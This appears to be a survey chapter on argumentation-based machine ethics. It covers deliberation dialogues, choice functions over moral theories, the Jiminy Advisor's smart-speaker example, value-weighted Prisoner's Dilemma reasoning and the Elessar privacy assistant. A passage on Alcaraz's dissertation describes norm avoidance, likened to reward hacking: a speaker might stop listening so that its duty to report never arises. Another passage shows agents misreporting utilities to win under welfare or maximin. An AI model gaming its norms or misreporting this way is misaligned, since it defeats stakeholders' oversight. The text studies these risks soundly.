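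An agent can still infer part of the other's order from its moves. If the other agent rejects an option that it knows to be cheap, it must rank something above cost. *Choosing persuasive arguments for action* (Black and Atkinson, 2011) describes a later system in which each agent models what the other cares about and uses this model to select arguments. A parents' agent with such a model would mention the law first. This would be an effective way to persuade the manufacturer, but the parents' agent ranks the law lowest, so it would not be stating its own reasons.

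### Does arguing lead to better agreements?

Black and Bentley (2011), in *An empirical study of a deliberation dialogue system*, used simulations to test whether exchanging arguments improves the outcome. They compared the dialogue system with a simpler procedure in which the agents exchange no arguments. Each agent lists the actions it already finds agreeable, and the pair looks for an action on both lists.

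Black and Bentley varied the number of values and the number of actions, each from two to ten in steps of two. For each combination, they varied the number of arguments from two to the maximum possible. They ran 1,000 random scenarios for every setting, about 1.8 million in total. In each scenario, a program generated the arguments, gave half to each agent, and assigned each agent a random ranking of the values.

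Each outcome's score depended on what the agents would think of it if they knew all the arguments. An action scored three points if both agents would find it agreeable, two if only one would, and one if neither would. The outcome scored zero if the agents failed to agree on an action.

The lists had no action in common more than half the time, while up to 90% of dialogues ended in agreement, depending on the setting. Whenever the lists overlapped, the dialogue also succeeded. The simpler procedure scored higher in fewer than 3% of runs. With only two actions to choose from, the methods tied more often than the dialogue scored higher. This matters because many moral questions are about whether or not to do one thing, and the dialogue takes more computing.

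The scoring favours the dialogue in two ways. When the lists shared several actions, Black and Bentley scored the simpler procedure on the worst of them, reasoning that it could guarantee nothing better. They also gave a point to an action that neither agent would accept with full knowledge. This may be reasonable when choosing a restaurant, since a mediocre dinner is better than going hungry, but it is harder to defend when deciding whether to call the police.

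Once more than about 80% of all possible arguments were present, any agreement the agents reached was likely to be one that neither would accept with full knowledge. With only two values, the threshold was about 95%. This is partly because the system is designed so that nothing can attack an argument against an action. When every possible argument is present, each action faces an objection based on the agent's highest value, so no argument for the action can survive.

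Black and Bentley acknowledge that real disputes may not resemble their random ones, in which arguments against actions are as common as arguments for them. They also did not compare the dialogue with more sophisticated ways for a group to decide, such as voting. Their results are good evidence that exchanging arguments helps two agents who have different information, but weaker evidence that it helps in moral disputes, where the parties may know the same facts and disagree about what matters.

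### Dialogues about the rules themselves

Whereas Black and Atkinson's agents choose a single action, the agents that Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues describe in *Dialogues on Moral Theories* (2018) choose the rules of their society. A moral theory here is a set of rules and a priority relation that determines which rule wins when two conflict. Each theory has a utility vector that lists the total welfare it would produce, followed by its value for each agent. Governatori and colleagues sketch how to calculate these numbers from the arguments that the rules generate. For example, a program could find the grounded extension and add up the value that the rules used in it have for each agent.

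A dialogue starts with an initial theory. At each step, the agents propose a set of theories, and a choice function selects one to replace the current theory. The dialogue ends when nobody proposes anything further. Governatori and colleagues consider three criteria for the choice function. Uᵢ(T) denotes the utility of theory T to agent i.

- Welfare selects a theory with the highest total utility, which is usually the sum of Uᵢ(T) over all agents.
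- Pareto selects any theory that no other proposal dominates. T′ dominates T if Uᵢ(T′) ≥ Uᵢ(T) for every agent and Uᵢ(T′) > Uᵢ(T) for at least one.
- Maximin selects a theory with the highest utility for the worst-off agent, that is, the largest minimum of Uᵢ(T).

Suppose three agents are considering four theories:

| Theory | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total | Lowest | Pareto optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
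| T1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 12 | 2 | Yes |
| T2 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 14 | 1 | Yes |
| T3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 | 3 | Yes |
| T4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 2 | No |

T2 is best by welfare and T3 is best by maximin. T4 fails the Pareto criterion because T1 is better for agents 1 and 2 and no worse for agent 3. The criterion doesn't rank T1, T2 and T3 against each other, since moving between any two of them makes some agent worse off.

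In an example from Governatori and colleagues, one agent has a high salary, one evades taxes and one is poor, and the current theory gives them utilities of 3, 1 and 1. The agents propose a crackdown on evasion with subsidies for the poor (2, 0, 6), a milder reform (2, 2, 2), and an amnesty for tax evaders (3, 3, 1). According to the paper, welfare selects the crackdown, maximin selects the milder reform, and Pareto optimality selects the amnesty. But by the paper's own definition, all three proposals are Pareto optimal. The amnesty differs from the others only in making nobody worse off than under the current theory. A rule that required this would let the tax evader veto the crackdown.

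In their main formal results, Governatori and colleagues state that, for each criterion, the final theory is optimal among all those proposed during the dialogue if the current theory always remains among the proposals. This is true for welfare and maximin, because the total or the minimum can never fall from one step to the next, but it is false for Pareto. Suppose the agents start with T1 and propose T1 and T2. Both are Pareto optimal, so the choice function may select T2. The agents then propose T2 and T4. Agent 1 prefers T2 and agent 3 prefers T4, so neither theory dominates the other and the function may select T4. The dialogue can end there, even though T1 dominates T4. Keeping every earlier proposal available would prevent this.

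They also state that a maximin dialogue ends with a higher total utility than it began with if some step improves the worst-off agent's position. A move from T1 to T3 is a counterexample, because it raises the lowest utility from 2 to 3 but reduces the total from 12 to 11.

An impartial choice function treats impartiality as a lottery, drawing a theory at random with an equal chance for each. With all four theories in the draw, T4 would win a quarter of the time, although everyone could do at least as well under T1. Governatori and colleagues suggest combining the lottery with another criterion, so that the lottery only breaks ties. Even then, the lottery gives the theories an equal chance, which is different from giving equal consideration to the people who will live under them.

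These dialogues involve little exchange of reasons. An agent can respond to a proposal with another proposal, but it can't explain what is wrong with the first one. Because a fixed rule combines the utilities, the procedure is closer to aggregation than to deliberation. The choice function also settles the main moral question in advance, much as the value order does in the smart home. Agent 3 ends up with 1 or 3 depending on whether the designer chose welfare or maximin, and the agents can't challenge that choice.

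### When an agreement has moral authority

Governatori and colleagues treat the theory that results from a moral dialogue as morally justified. Philosophers who base morality on agreement usually require more than agreement itself, since people can agree out of ignorance or fear, or because they are outnumbered.

John Rawls asks what principles people would choose in an "original position", in which they know general facts about the world but not who they are in it. He argues that people behind this "veil of ignorance" would accept inequalities only if they most benefit the least advantaged. This corresponds to choosing T3. Governatori and colleagues draw on Rawls's idea but say they don't aim to reproduce his justification for maximin.

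The justification is also disputed. A person with an equal chance of being any of the three agents would have an expected utility of about 4.7 under T2 and 3.7 under T3. The economist John Harsanyi argued that a rational person in that situation would maximise the average, which favours T2. Rawls replied that people in the original position have no basis for assigning such probabilities and have strong reasons to avoid the worst outcome.

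Rawls's procedure doesn't need a dialogue. *Democratic Justice, Argumentative Dialogue, And Political Legitimacy* (1998) calls it "monological", because everyone behind the veil of ignorance reasons the same way and one person chosen at random could reason for all of them. One objection is that this leaves out the different perspectives that people legitimately bring to a question.

Jürgen Habermas holds that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept the consequences of everyone following it, and that they must find this out through actual discussion. Anyone able to take part may do so, question or introduce any claim, and express their wishes and needs. Nobody may use force or pressure to stop them, and speakers must say only what they believe.

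A protocol can enforce some of these conditions well. For example, it can admit everyone who wants to take part, which McBurney and Parsons list among thirteen requirements for a good protocol in *Desiderata for dialogue-game protocols for agent interactions*. They also want participants to know the rules beforehand and to be free to retract commitments and change their preferences. Hitchcock and colleagues' protocol gives everyone a right to demand justification, while Black and Atkinson's has no move for asking a question. A designer could even make the veil of ignorance fairly literal by showing an agent the utilities in the table without telling it which column belongs to the person it represents, although an agent with enough background knowledge might guess.

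Rawls and Habermas differ on whether the parties must agree for the same reasons. For Habermas, a moral consensus rests on reasons that convince everyone in the same way, and an agreement that each party accepts for its own reasons is a compromise. The choice of the Italian restaurant would be a compromise by this standard. In his later work, Rawls accepts an "overlapping consensus", in which people support the same political principles from within different moral or religious outlooks. A protocol could approximate Habermas's stricter condition by requiring both agents to endorse the same argument before they can agree, though it could not ensure that this argument was what convinced them.

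McBurney and Parsons argue that a protocol should refer only to behaviour that others can verify, because a sufficiently clever agent can always simulate whatever mental state the rules demand. This makes sincerity difficult to enforce. A public commitment store helps expose an agent that contradicts itself, but not one that lies consistently. Whether a machine can be sincere at all is a separate question.

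An agent can gain by lying about its utilities under welfare or maximin, the two criteria that compare utilities between agents. If agent 3 reports ten times its real utilities, welfare selects T3 instead of T2, and agent 3 gets 3 instead of 1. Under maximin, agent 1 can claim that every theory except T2 would leave it with nothing. T2 then has the highest minimum, and agent 1 gets 9 instead of 4. Even honest agents could distort the welfare result if they measured utility on different scales. Differences of scale don't affect the Pareto criterion, because it never compares one agent's gain with another's loss.

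A protocol can partly ensure equal standing. McBurney and Parsons require it to treat participants equally or to state where it doesn't, and strict turn-taking stops one agent from dominating the conversation. But the teenager still depends on his parents for money and a place to live, so he may keep quiet about something he has every right to say. The manufacturer can afford better software, which will find more arguments and better replies. Unanimity gives each party a veto, but the vetoes carry different bargaining power because failure to agree affects each party differently. The teenager can simply refuse to agree if the house does nothing when the dialogue fails, but he has to accept almost anything his parents propose if it calls the police by default.

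## Combining the norms of several stakeholders in one machine

A smart device that has to make a moral decision in the middle of the night can't consult its manufacturer or the legislature. Liao and colleagues (2023) address this with the Jiminy Advisor, a software component named after the cricket who advises Pinocchio. Their design stores the moral views of each stakeholder in the machine beforehand. A stakeholder is a person or body affected by the machine's conduct, whose moral views should count in its decisions. Jiminy builds arguments from the stored views and gives the device a recommendation.

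The 2019 version used a supplied ranking of values to decide whether the smart home should call the police. The 2023 system has no such ranking, because the parties may not agree on one. Liao and colleagues compare stakeholders to countries in international law, none of which ranks above the others. Jiminy ranks the parties only as a last resort, using rules that depend on the situation.

### Three kinds of norm

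Each stakeholder's views form a normative system, the set of rules by which that party determines what is obligatory, permitted, or counts as what. The simplest version is a table in which an engineer lists situations and the stakeholder ticks what the device should do in each. Tables are easy to fill in, but they cover only the situations on the list. Jiminy uses three kinds of rule instead:

- A regulative norm creates an obligation. For example, a device that collects data about its users should protect their privacy.
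- A constitutive norm says what something counts as in a given context. A signature counts as a contract if it is on a document that states the terms, but not if it is on a blank sheet of paper.
- A permissive norm makes an exception to an obligation. A professional must normally keep a client's secrets, but may break confidentiality if the client is a danger to others.

Constitutive norms turn brute facts, such as a signature, into institutional facts, such as a contract. Two parties can therefore agree about what happened but classify it differently. Liao and colleagues call this a normative conflict and give the example of a conversation that only one party considers blasphemy. The conflict becomes a moral dilemma if the parties derive incompatible obligations from their classifications, for instance because only one of them wants the device to call the police.

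Jiminy derives obligations from facts in two steps. It first applies the constitutive norms repeatedly until they yield nothing new. If K is the set of brute facts and C(F) is the set of conclusions that the constitutive norms yield from a set of facts F, then:

F₀ = K, and Fₙ₊₁ = Fₙ ∪ C(Fₙ)

It then applies the regulative and permissive norms once to the final set of facts. It never treats an obligation as a fact and derives something else from it. If a company ought to register in Norway, for example, it doesn't follow that the company is doing business there legally. The procedure also doesn't allow reasoning by cases. Suppose one norm forbids radios in the park and another forbids them in the classroom. If the facts establish only that someone is in one of the two places, Jiminy can't derive that radios are forbidden.

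Each derivation is an argument, and its type determines what it can override. Brute facts override institutional facts, and both override obligations, since letting obligations override facts would be wishful thinking. Permissions also override obligations, because their purpose is to make exceptions. Permissions never conflict with each other. Conflicting obligations have equal priority unless something else ranks them. An attack succeeds if the attacking argument ranks at least as high as its target. If it ranks lower, the target defeats it.

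### The smart speaker

The main example is a smart speaker that records what people say at home. The speaker's recordings indicate a grave danger to society, such as a situation in which many people could die. Three stakeholders have supplied six norms:

| Stakeholder | Norm | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A manufacturer's device should comply with the law | Regulative |
| Law | A company doing business legally in Norway must comply with the GDPR, the European data-protection regulation | Regulative |
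| Household | A device that collects user data should protect its users' privacy | Regulative |
| Household | A device that finds a grave threat to society should report it to the authorities | Regulative |
| Manufacturer | A device that finds such a threat should collect user data without explicit permission | Regulative |
| Manufacturer | Being a registered company in Norway counts as doing business there legally | Constitutive |

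The stakeholders also share a list of which obligations exclude, or "attack", which others. Protecting privacy and complying with the law attack each other, as do protecting privacy and collecting data without permission. Collecting data without permission and complying with the GDPR also attack each other. The other two attacks go only one way, from collecting data without permission to complying with the law, and from protecting privacy to reporting the threat.

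Jiminy checks for a dilemma at up to four levels. The sets in the last column come from preferred extensions, the largest sets of arguments that can defend themselves.

| Level | What Jiminy considers | Obligations in each acceptable set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each stakeholder's arguments alone | Law: comply with the law. Household: protect privacy. Manufacturer: collect without permission |
| 2 | All these arguments in one graph | {collect without permission, report} or {protect privacy} |
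| 3 | All norms pooled, so that one argument can use norms from several parties | {comply with the law, report, comply with the GDPR} or {collect without permission, report} or {protect privacy, comply with the GDPR} |
| 4 | The pooled norms plus rules about which stakeholder prevails | {comply with the law, report, comply with the GDPR} |

At level 1, the household has two conflicting norms. Its privacy argument defeats its reporting argument because only the privacy argument attacks the other. Each stakeholder is then left with one obligation, and these obligations all conflict with one another.

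At level 2, complying with the law appears in neither set. The argument for collecting data attacks it, and only the argument for privacy could counter this attack, but that argument is also incompatible with complying with the law. Reporting returns in the first set because the argument for collecting data defeats the argument for privacy.

Pooling the norms at level 3 creates a new argument. The manufacturer's norm establishes that the company does business in Norway, and the law requires such companies to comply with the GDPR, so the obligation follows only when the two parties' norms are combined. The new argument attacks the manufacturer's own case for collecting data without permission and makes complying with the law defensible again. There are now three acceptable sets instead of two, so Liao and colleagues acknowledge that pooling has made the dilemma worse.

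Level 4 adds three rules. The law prevails over the manufacturer if the device collects data. The law prevails over the household if there is a grave threat; otherwise the household prevails over the law. In this case the law prevails over both the manufacturer and the household. The argument for complying with the law now defeats the arguments for privacy and for collecting data. Since the privacy argument is defeated, no argument attacks the one for reporting the threat. Jiminy advises the speaker to comply with the law, report the threat and comply with the GDPR. If there were no threat, it would advise the speaker to protect privacy and comply with the GDPR.

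The priority rules are also arguments, and the parties can dispute the conditions that trigger them, such as whether a situation is life-threatening. Jiminy therefore applies the priorities in each candidate set, works out which attacks now succeed, and keeps the set only if it is still acceptable. A further check is meant to stop a stakeholder from gaining priority through its own opinion alone. The facts and classifications behind a priority must be acceptable before any priority applies. This check works only if somebody has stored an objection. If a rule favours the manufacturer in emergencies, and only the manufacturer has a norm about what counts as an emergency, its classification goes unopposed.

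### When one permission settles the matter

Liao and colleagues also describe a variant in which Jiminy doesn't have to rank the stakeholders. They replace the law's GDPR norm with a permission for a company doing business legally in Norway to leave its users' privacy unprotected. Nothing changes at levels 1 and 2, because the permission applies only in combination with the manufacturer's norm about registration. At level 3, according to the paper, the permission defeats both the privacy argument and the argument for collecting data, and one acceptable set remains: comply with the law and report the threat.

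The permission clearly defeats the privacy argument, but why it also defeats the argument for collecting data is less clear, because permission to leave privacy unprotected doesn't ordinarily conflict with collecting data without consent. It does defeat both arguments if it is a permission to comply with the law, which the paper's notation allows because it treats complying with the law as an opposite of protecting privacy. On the ordinary reading, the permission defeats only the privacy argument. Level 3 still resolves the dilemma by leaving a single set, but that set includes collecting data without consent and reporting the threat, and no longer includes complying with the law.

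### Explaining the advice

The stakeholders may not know what norms the others have stored, so Jiminy has to explain its recommendations. Drawing on social science research, Liao and colleagues say that a good explanation is contrastive, meaning that it shows why the device did one thing and not another. It also selects one or two causes and takes account of what the listener already knows. Their method deals mainly with the contrast, and they leave the other two features to existing work on explanatory dialogues.

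An explanation has two parts. The first shows how an argument's conclusion follows from its premises. For example, the speaker should report the threat because its recordings indicate a grave danger, and the household has a norm that devices should report such dangers. The second uses the graph to show which accepted arguments defeat the objections to that argument.

Suppose a member of the household asks why the speaker reported the conversation instead of protecting the family's privacy. Jiminy can answer that the privacy argument was the only objection to reporting, and that the argument for complying with the law defeated it. If she asks why that argument prevailed, Jiminy can answer that the law takes priority over the household when there is a grave threat. This explanation isn't circular, as the one from the graph alone was in the smart home case, because nothing defeats the argument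 for complying with the law once the priorities apply.

Jiminy can show her which fact triggered the priority rule, but it has no stored reason why the law should prevail in such cases. This explanation is still more useful to her than a mathematical proof that the device behaves as specified. In an earlier manuscript of the article, Liao and colleagues argue that a proof may satisfy a regulator but doesn't explain a decision to ordinary people.

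### Stopping early

A self-driving car may not have time for all four levels. Liao and colleagues suggest running Jiminy as an anytime algorithm, which can stop at a deadline and return the best answer found so far. It would start at level 1 and go up a level whenever time allowed. The designer could also save time by limiting the search for dilemmas to the most urgent obligations.

Jiminy's recommendation is defined only at a level without a dilemma, and in the smart speaker example levels 1 to 3 all have one. If time ran out before level 4, Jiminy would have no recommendation to return. Liao and colleagues mention two options for dilemmas that remain after level 4, which a designer could also use here. Jiminy could leave the device free to choose among its available actions, or pass on the obligations from a group of acceptable sets that don't conflict. At level 2, the second option would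 mean either collecting data without permission and reporting the threat, or protecting privacy. Neither set includes complying with the law, which the full procedure recommends.

Even when time isn't short, stakeholders in sensitive applications might agree to accept the first level that resolves the dilemma, so that Jiminy ranks the stakeholders only if it has to. They might also object to level 3, where Jiminy can combine one party's norms with a rival's judgments, as it does with the manufacturer's norm about registration. Liao and colleagues still expect higher levels to give better advice in general, because Jiminy takes more arguments into account there.

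### How much depends on the inputs

The priority rules at level 4 come from outside the system. Liao and colleagues take them as given and say their source depends on the application. They suggest some could come from law, such as the rules that determine which country's law applies to a dispute. They also see the rules as a safeguard against bias in the norms that stakeholders supply. But whoever writes the rules could be biased too, and in the smart-speaker example the rules decide the most important question.

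There are six ways to rank the three stakeholders. If the law ranks above the household, Jiminy recommends complying with the law, reporting the threat and complying with the GDPR. If the household ranks above the law, Jiminy recommends protecting privacy and complying with the GDPR, so the speaker doesn't report a danger that could kill many people. This is odd because the household is the only stakeholder with a norm in favour of reporting, yet its wish to report a threat prevails only when the law overrules its wish for privacy. The rules at level 4 rank stakeholders, not norms, so they can't put the household's concern for safety above its concern for privacy. The framework allows finer priorities between obligations, but the paper doesn't specify them.

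The manufacturer's rank does not affect the outcome, because when Jiminy compares arguments that use several parties' norms, it ignores any party that both arguments have in common. The GDPR argument uses norms from the law and the manufacturer, while the argument for collecting data uses only the manufacturer's. Once the manufacturer is ignored, only the GDPR argument has a party left, the law, so it wins automatically, even if a rule says that the manufacturer prevails over the law.

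The stakeholders also have to share a vocabulary, a set of observed facts and the list of incompatible obligations. They can disagree about whether something counts as blasphemy, but they must all have a term for it. Liao and colleagues note that the parties could use constitutive norms to debate whether the speaker has found a threat, which the example treats as a brute fact only to keep it short. The stakeholders can't debate the list of incompatibilities in this way, and it affects the outcome as much as the norms do. Under the list, a device can't both comply with the law and protect privacy, although data-protection law exists partly to protect privacy. If these two obligations were compatible and nothing else changed, Jiminy would recommend both, along with complying with the GDPR. The privacy argument would then defeat the reporting argument, and the speaker would not report the threat.

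Another limitation is that the stakeholders can't respond while the machine is deciding, so they must predict which situations will be morally sensitive and store norms for them. Liao and colleagues reply that laws aren't written with every future danger in mind either, and that people sometimes learn only afterwards that they acted wrongly. Stakeholders can amend their norms offline when a new problem arises. The norms are also public, so other parties can criticise them.

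The comparison with law is fair when it comes to writing the rules. But when a case doesn't fit the rules, a court can interpret them, and the people involved can argue about how they apply. Jiminy treats a situation as morally sensitive only if it meets the conditions of at least one stored norm about obligations or classifications. If nobody foresaw a situation, the device may follow its ordinary program, however serious the matter is. In the manuscript, Liao and colleagues consider giving users a switch that disengages Jiminy. This would let a user respond immediately, but it would also remove the constraints that protect everyone else.

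Jiminy can also require a lot of computation, because n arguments have 2ⁿ subsets, which is 64 for the six main arguments about the smart speaker but more than a billion for thirty arguments. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the number of candidate sets grows exponentially as Jiminy moves up the levels, although an extended abstract of theirs describes the approach as tractable. To reduce the computation, they suggest stopping early or, at level 4, settling the classifications and priorities before adding the obligations. Jiminy could also use the grounded extension, which is unique and quicker to compute but often produces no advice. For the smart speaker, it would leave no obligations at level 2 and therefore no dilemma, so a system that stopped at the first level without a dilemma would recommend nothing.

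### From worked example to working system

The 2023 article supports its design with definitions, proofs and worked examples. These show that the procedure is coherent, but not whether people would accept its advice or whether engineers could write the norms for a real product. Later work has begun to address both questions.

Alcaraz's doctoral dissertation from Luxembourg, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), combines Jiminy's approach with reinforcement learning. Alcaraz argues that systems like Jiminy often struggle in large or uncertain environments, where the consequences of an action are unclear and breaking some rule may be unavoidable. Systems that learn by trial and error cope better with such environments, but nobody can be sure what they have learned. In Alcaraz's system, π-NoCCHIO, a learning agent pursues its task while advisors representing the stakeholders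 use argumentation to determine whether a norm applies in the current situation. The agent learns to take violations into account as well as rewards. Alcaraz tests the system in simulated taxi environments, with norms such as a ban on speeding. These environments are simple, and the moral stakes are much lower than in the smart-speaker case.

Alcaraz also tries to reduce the work of writing norms by hand. Engineers must specify each norm, the reasons that can make it irrelevant, and any further reasons that bring it back into force. The dissertation presents an algorithm that extracts such reasons and the relations between them from data. This could make it easier to build advisors for many situations, though a stakeholder would still need to check that they accept the extracted reasons.

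A learning agent may learn to escape a norm by creating conditions in which the norm no longer applies, a risk that doesn't arise in the original worked examples. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance, proposes ways to reduce it, and compares it to reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward. For example, a speaker trained to avoid making unwelcome reports might learn to stop listening before it hears enough to identify a threat. It would violate no norm about reporting, because the condition for reporting would never hold.

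User studies seem to be at an earlier stage. Pardo, van der Torre and Yu present Jiminy as an example of an intelligent reasoner, together with dialogues for moral persuasion, and end with observations on building a platform for user experiments. The University of Luxembourg lists the 2023 system, under the name Autonomous Jiminy, as a predecessor of the DJ4ME project and of a "Dialogue Jiminy".

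### Whether the stored stakeholders take part

Jiminy as a whole evaluates arguments, which is the middle of the three senses of taking part described in the first section. Its stored representatives of the stakeholders, which Liao and colleagues call "avatars" and describe as a moral council, do less. Each avatar only supplies arguments from rules that its stakeholder wrote earlier, and the reasoning engine weighs them. The avatars therefore come closest to the least demanding sense, passing on what somebody else has said.

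For the same reason, the "moral agreement" that Jiminy reaches is an agreement between arguments. When the speaker reports the threat, the household's stored privacy norm doesn't change, and the household may object strongly when it finds out. Liao and colleagues suggest that a device with its own moral reasoning could join the council as another stakeholder, but this alone wouldn't give any member a way to change its mind.

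The people whom the avatars represent can change their own norms. A family might read Jiminy's explanation, notice that the family's privacy norm would have kept the speaker silent about a danger to many lives, and add an exception for such cases. The family would be revising its view for a reason, but only after the speaker had acted.

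## Reasoning about what other agents do, value and say

Jiminy's stakeholders store their norms in advance and then play no further part in the decision. Many machines have to make decisions while other agents are still acting and talking. The outcome of a machine's choice may depend on what the others do at the same moment, the machine may need to know whether their conduct makes them suitable partners, and what they say may be its only source for the facts. In each case, the machine needs some model of the other agents.

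| Task | Inputs | Steps | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing when the result depends on others | The actions open to everyone, the values each combination promotes, and how likely the others are to act in each way | Compare the agent's own actions across everything the others might do | An action and an argument for it |
| Judging another agent's conduct | An observed action and whatever the judge knows of the other's beliefs and ethics | Work out which actions were right and check whether the observed one is among them | A verdict on the action |
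| Weighing testimony | Conflicting reports and some idea of how reliable their sources are | Decide which claims to accept, then apply moral rules to them | A decision or a warning |

### Choosing when others are choosing too

Atkinson and Bench-Capon represent such situations as a graph of states. Each arrow stands for a joint action, made up of one action by each agent. The agents need not be cooperating or even know about each other. Labels on the arrow show which values the change promotes or demotes. The labels can also reflect what an action is worth in itself. For example, Tom and Dick both get fish whichever of them goes fishing, but only Tom's trip promotes pleasure, because he enjoys fishing and Dick doesn't.

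In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's earlier method, an agent picks a joint action that promotes values it favours, then uses the practical-reasoning scheme to argue for its own part in that action. The obvious objection is that the other agent may do something else. To answer it, the first agent must show why the other would choose the right action, which means guessing the other's beliefs, how it ranks its values and what it guesses about the first agent. *Taking Account of the Actions of Others in Value-based Reasoning* (2018) concludes that an agent can rarely justify so many assumptions. Experiments with people support this conclusion, since behaviour in simple bargaining games varies widely between and within cultures.

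Their 2018 method drops these assumptions. The agent considers every joint action that contains a given action of its own and asks how good each would be by its own values. If p is the probability that the others respond as the agent hopes, the expected utility of the action is:

p × (utility if they do) + (1 − p) × (utility of the worst alternative)

Using the worst alternative makes the result a lower bound when the others have more than two possible responses.

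Atkinson and Bench-Capon apply the method to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Each receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator receives nothing. A player who cares only about money should defect, because defecting pays more whatever the other player does.

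Suppose the agent also cares about the other player's money, but only half as much as its own. The table shows gains and losses relative to 1, the amount a player can guarantee by defecting.

| Agent | Other player | Agent's gain | Other's gain | Utility to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Cooperates | Defects | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 4 | −1 | 3.5 |
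| Defects | Defects | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the other player cooperates with probability p, the expected utility of cooperating is 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, and that of defecting is 3.5p. The two are equal when p is about 0.67, so the agent should cooperate when p is lower and defect when it is higher.

The agent cooperates with players who will probably exploit it, which is the reverse of how most people think about trust. It does this because it values the payoff of 5 that a defector receives. In a sample dialogue from the paper, an adviser called White objects to the weight of one half because it implies that the agent would be happy to be cheated.

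For a general weight w on the other player's money, cooperating and defecting are equally good when p = (4w − 1) / (1 + w). Defecting is at least as good at every p if w is 0.25 or less, and cooperating is at least as good at every p if w is two thirds or more. (Atkinson and Bench-Capon put the lower limit at 0.2, but their payoffs give 0.25.) The strongest argument an adviser can give for an action is that it is best whatever the other player does. A weaker one is that it is best if the other player is likely enough to cooperate, or to defect. The weakest is that its expected utility is never negative, which shows that the action is harmless but not that it is best.

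The other side can ask critical questions about whether the argument includes an irrelevant value, omits a relevant one, or gives a value too much or too little weight. Black, who argues for cooperation in the sample dialogue, adds guilt at betraying a cooperator. With a weight of one half, guilt reduces the utility of defecting against a cooperator from 3.5 to 3, and cooperating is then at least as good at every p. The smart home in the 2019 paper could not argue about its value order, but here the parties discuss the weights. In a deliberation, neither party can set the weights alone, so they need a further dialogue to settle them.

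To test the model, Atkinson and Bench-Capon use the Ultimatum Game, in which one player offers another a share of some money and both get nothing if the second player refuses. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues had studied how people in fifteen small-scale societies play it. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, hunters share meat widely but often reluctantly, so for them the model gives no weight to generosity and some to equality. It then recommends an equal split if the chance of acceptance is below 0.4 and a low offer otherwise. The most common offer was an equal split in a large camp where people rejected 80% of low offers, and 20% of the money in a small camp where they rejected 31%.

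The fit is good, but Atkinson and Bench-Capon chose the weights themselves after reading the study. They acknowledge that a proper test would first measure people's values, perhaps by questionnaire, and then compare how those people play with the model's predictions. The model also compares offers as if they were equally likely to be accepted, although people are much more likely to accept an equal split than a low offer.

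The method still needs an estimate of p, and a wrong estimate can lower the agent's expected utility. If the agent with a weight of one half expects cooperation with a probability of 0.9, it defects. If the true probability is 0.1, defecting has an expected utility of 0.35, while cooperating has 1.2. The loss is smaller in the opposite case, where the agent expects 0.1 but the true probability is 0.9. It then cooperates and gets an expected utility of 2.8 instead of 3.15. The method is most useful when one action is best at every p, because a wrong estimate then does no harm.

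An agent that gives weight to the other player's gain can also misjudge what counts as a gain for that player, and a better estimate of p would not correct this error. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, accepting a large gift creates an obligation that the giver may call in later, and people there often reject offers of more than half the money. An agent that counted such an offer as pure benefit to the receiver would be making an assumption about the receiver's values.

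### Acting for one user among several

A personal assistant can't avoid such assumptions, because what it does for its owner affects other people. *Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) describes assistants that weigh the values of everyone a decision affects. Its example is a phone app that decides who may see its user's location. Frank, a student, is in Times Square with his uncle Harold. Frank has promised his mother Grace that she will always know where he is when he is away from home, and he enjoys the attention that a public post brings. Harold, who values privacy highly, has forbidden Frank to share his location publicly.

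The app can share the location with everyone, with common friends or with Grace alone. For each option it has a number for how well the option serves each value of each person, as well as a weight for how much that person cares about the value. It then proceeds in four steps:

1. For each value, find the best and worst result that any option gives.
2. For each option, calculate the loss on each value: the weight times the fraction of that range by which the option falls short of the best.
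3. Add up the losses to get S, and record the largest single loss as R.
4. Rescale S and R so that the best option scores 0 on each and the worst scores 1, then combine them as Q = kS + (1 − k)R. The lowest Q wins, unless another option is too close to it to separate them.

The number k determines how much the total matters compared with the largest loss. In the example it is 0.5.

| Option | Frank's losses | Harold's losses | S | R | Q |
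|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Grace only | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

The app tells only Grace, which keeps Frank's promise and respects Harold's prohibition. It would have told everyone if it had considered only the total loss, or if k had been above 0.75.

Ajmeri and colleagues describe this as a way to apply Rawls's maximin principle, because R is meant to protect the person who does worst. But R is the largest loss on a single value, and a person can lose on several values at once. Sharing with Grace alone makes Frank lose 2 on pleasure, 2 on recognition and 1 on security. The evaluation measures experience as the weighted sum of a person's numbers, and by that measure Frank gets only 0.5 from this option. The worst-off person under either alternative is Harold, who gets 1.5. A maximin rule applied to people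 would therefore reject the option the app chooses. Harold's prohibition and how much his privacy matters to him still make a good case for the choice.

To evaluate Elessar, Ajmeri and colleagues surveyed 58 university students about who should see their location in eight situations, including a graduation, a hurricane and a visit to a bar with a fake ID. They used the answers to create 580 simulated users, who moved between these places for 2,000 steps in each of three runs. They compared Elessar with three simpler strategies: doing what the phone's owner prefers, choosing the most restrictive policy that anyone's values support, and following the majority.

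| Strategy | Average experience | Worst individual experience | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| Owner's preference | 1.226 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Most restrictive | 1.065 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
| Majority | 1.276 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

Fairness here is the reciprocal of the gap between the best-off and worst-off users. Elessar did best on all three measures, and it roughly halved the worst loss compared with following the owner's preference or the majority's. In a society where most people were relaxed about privacy, the majority strategy had a marginally higher average, 1.387 against 1.383, but a lower worst case. The most restrictive policy did worst, perhaps because people do not always want secrecy. One respondent, for example, wanted everyone to know their location during a hurricane.

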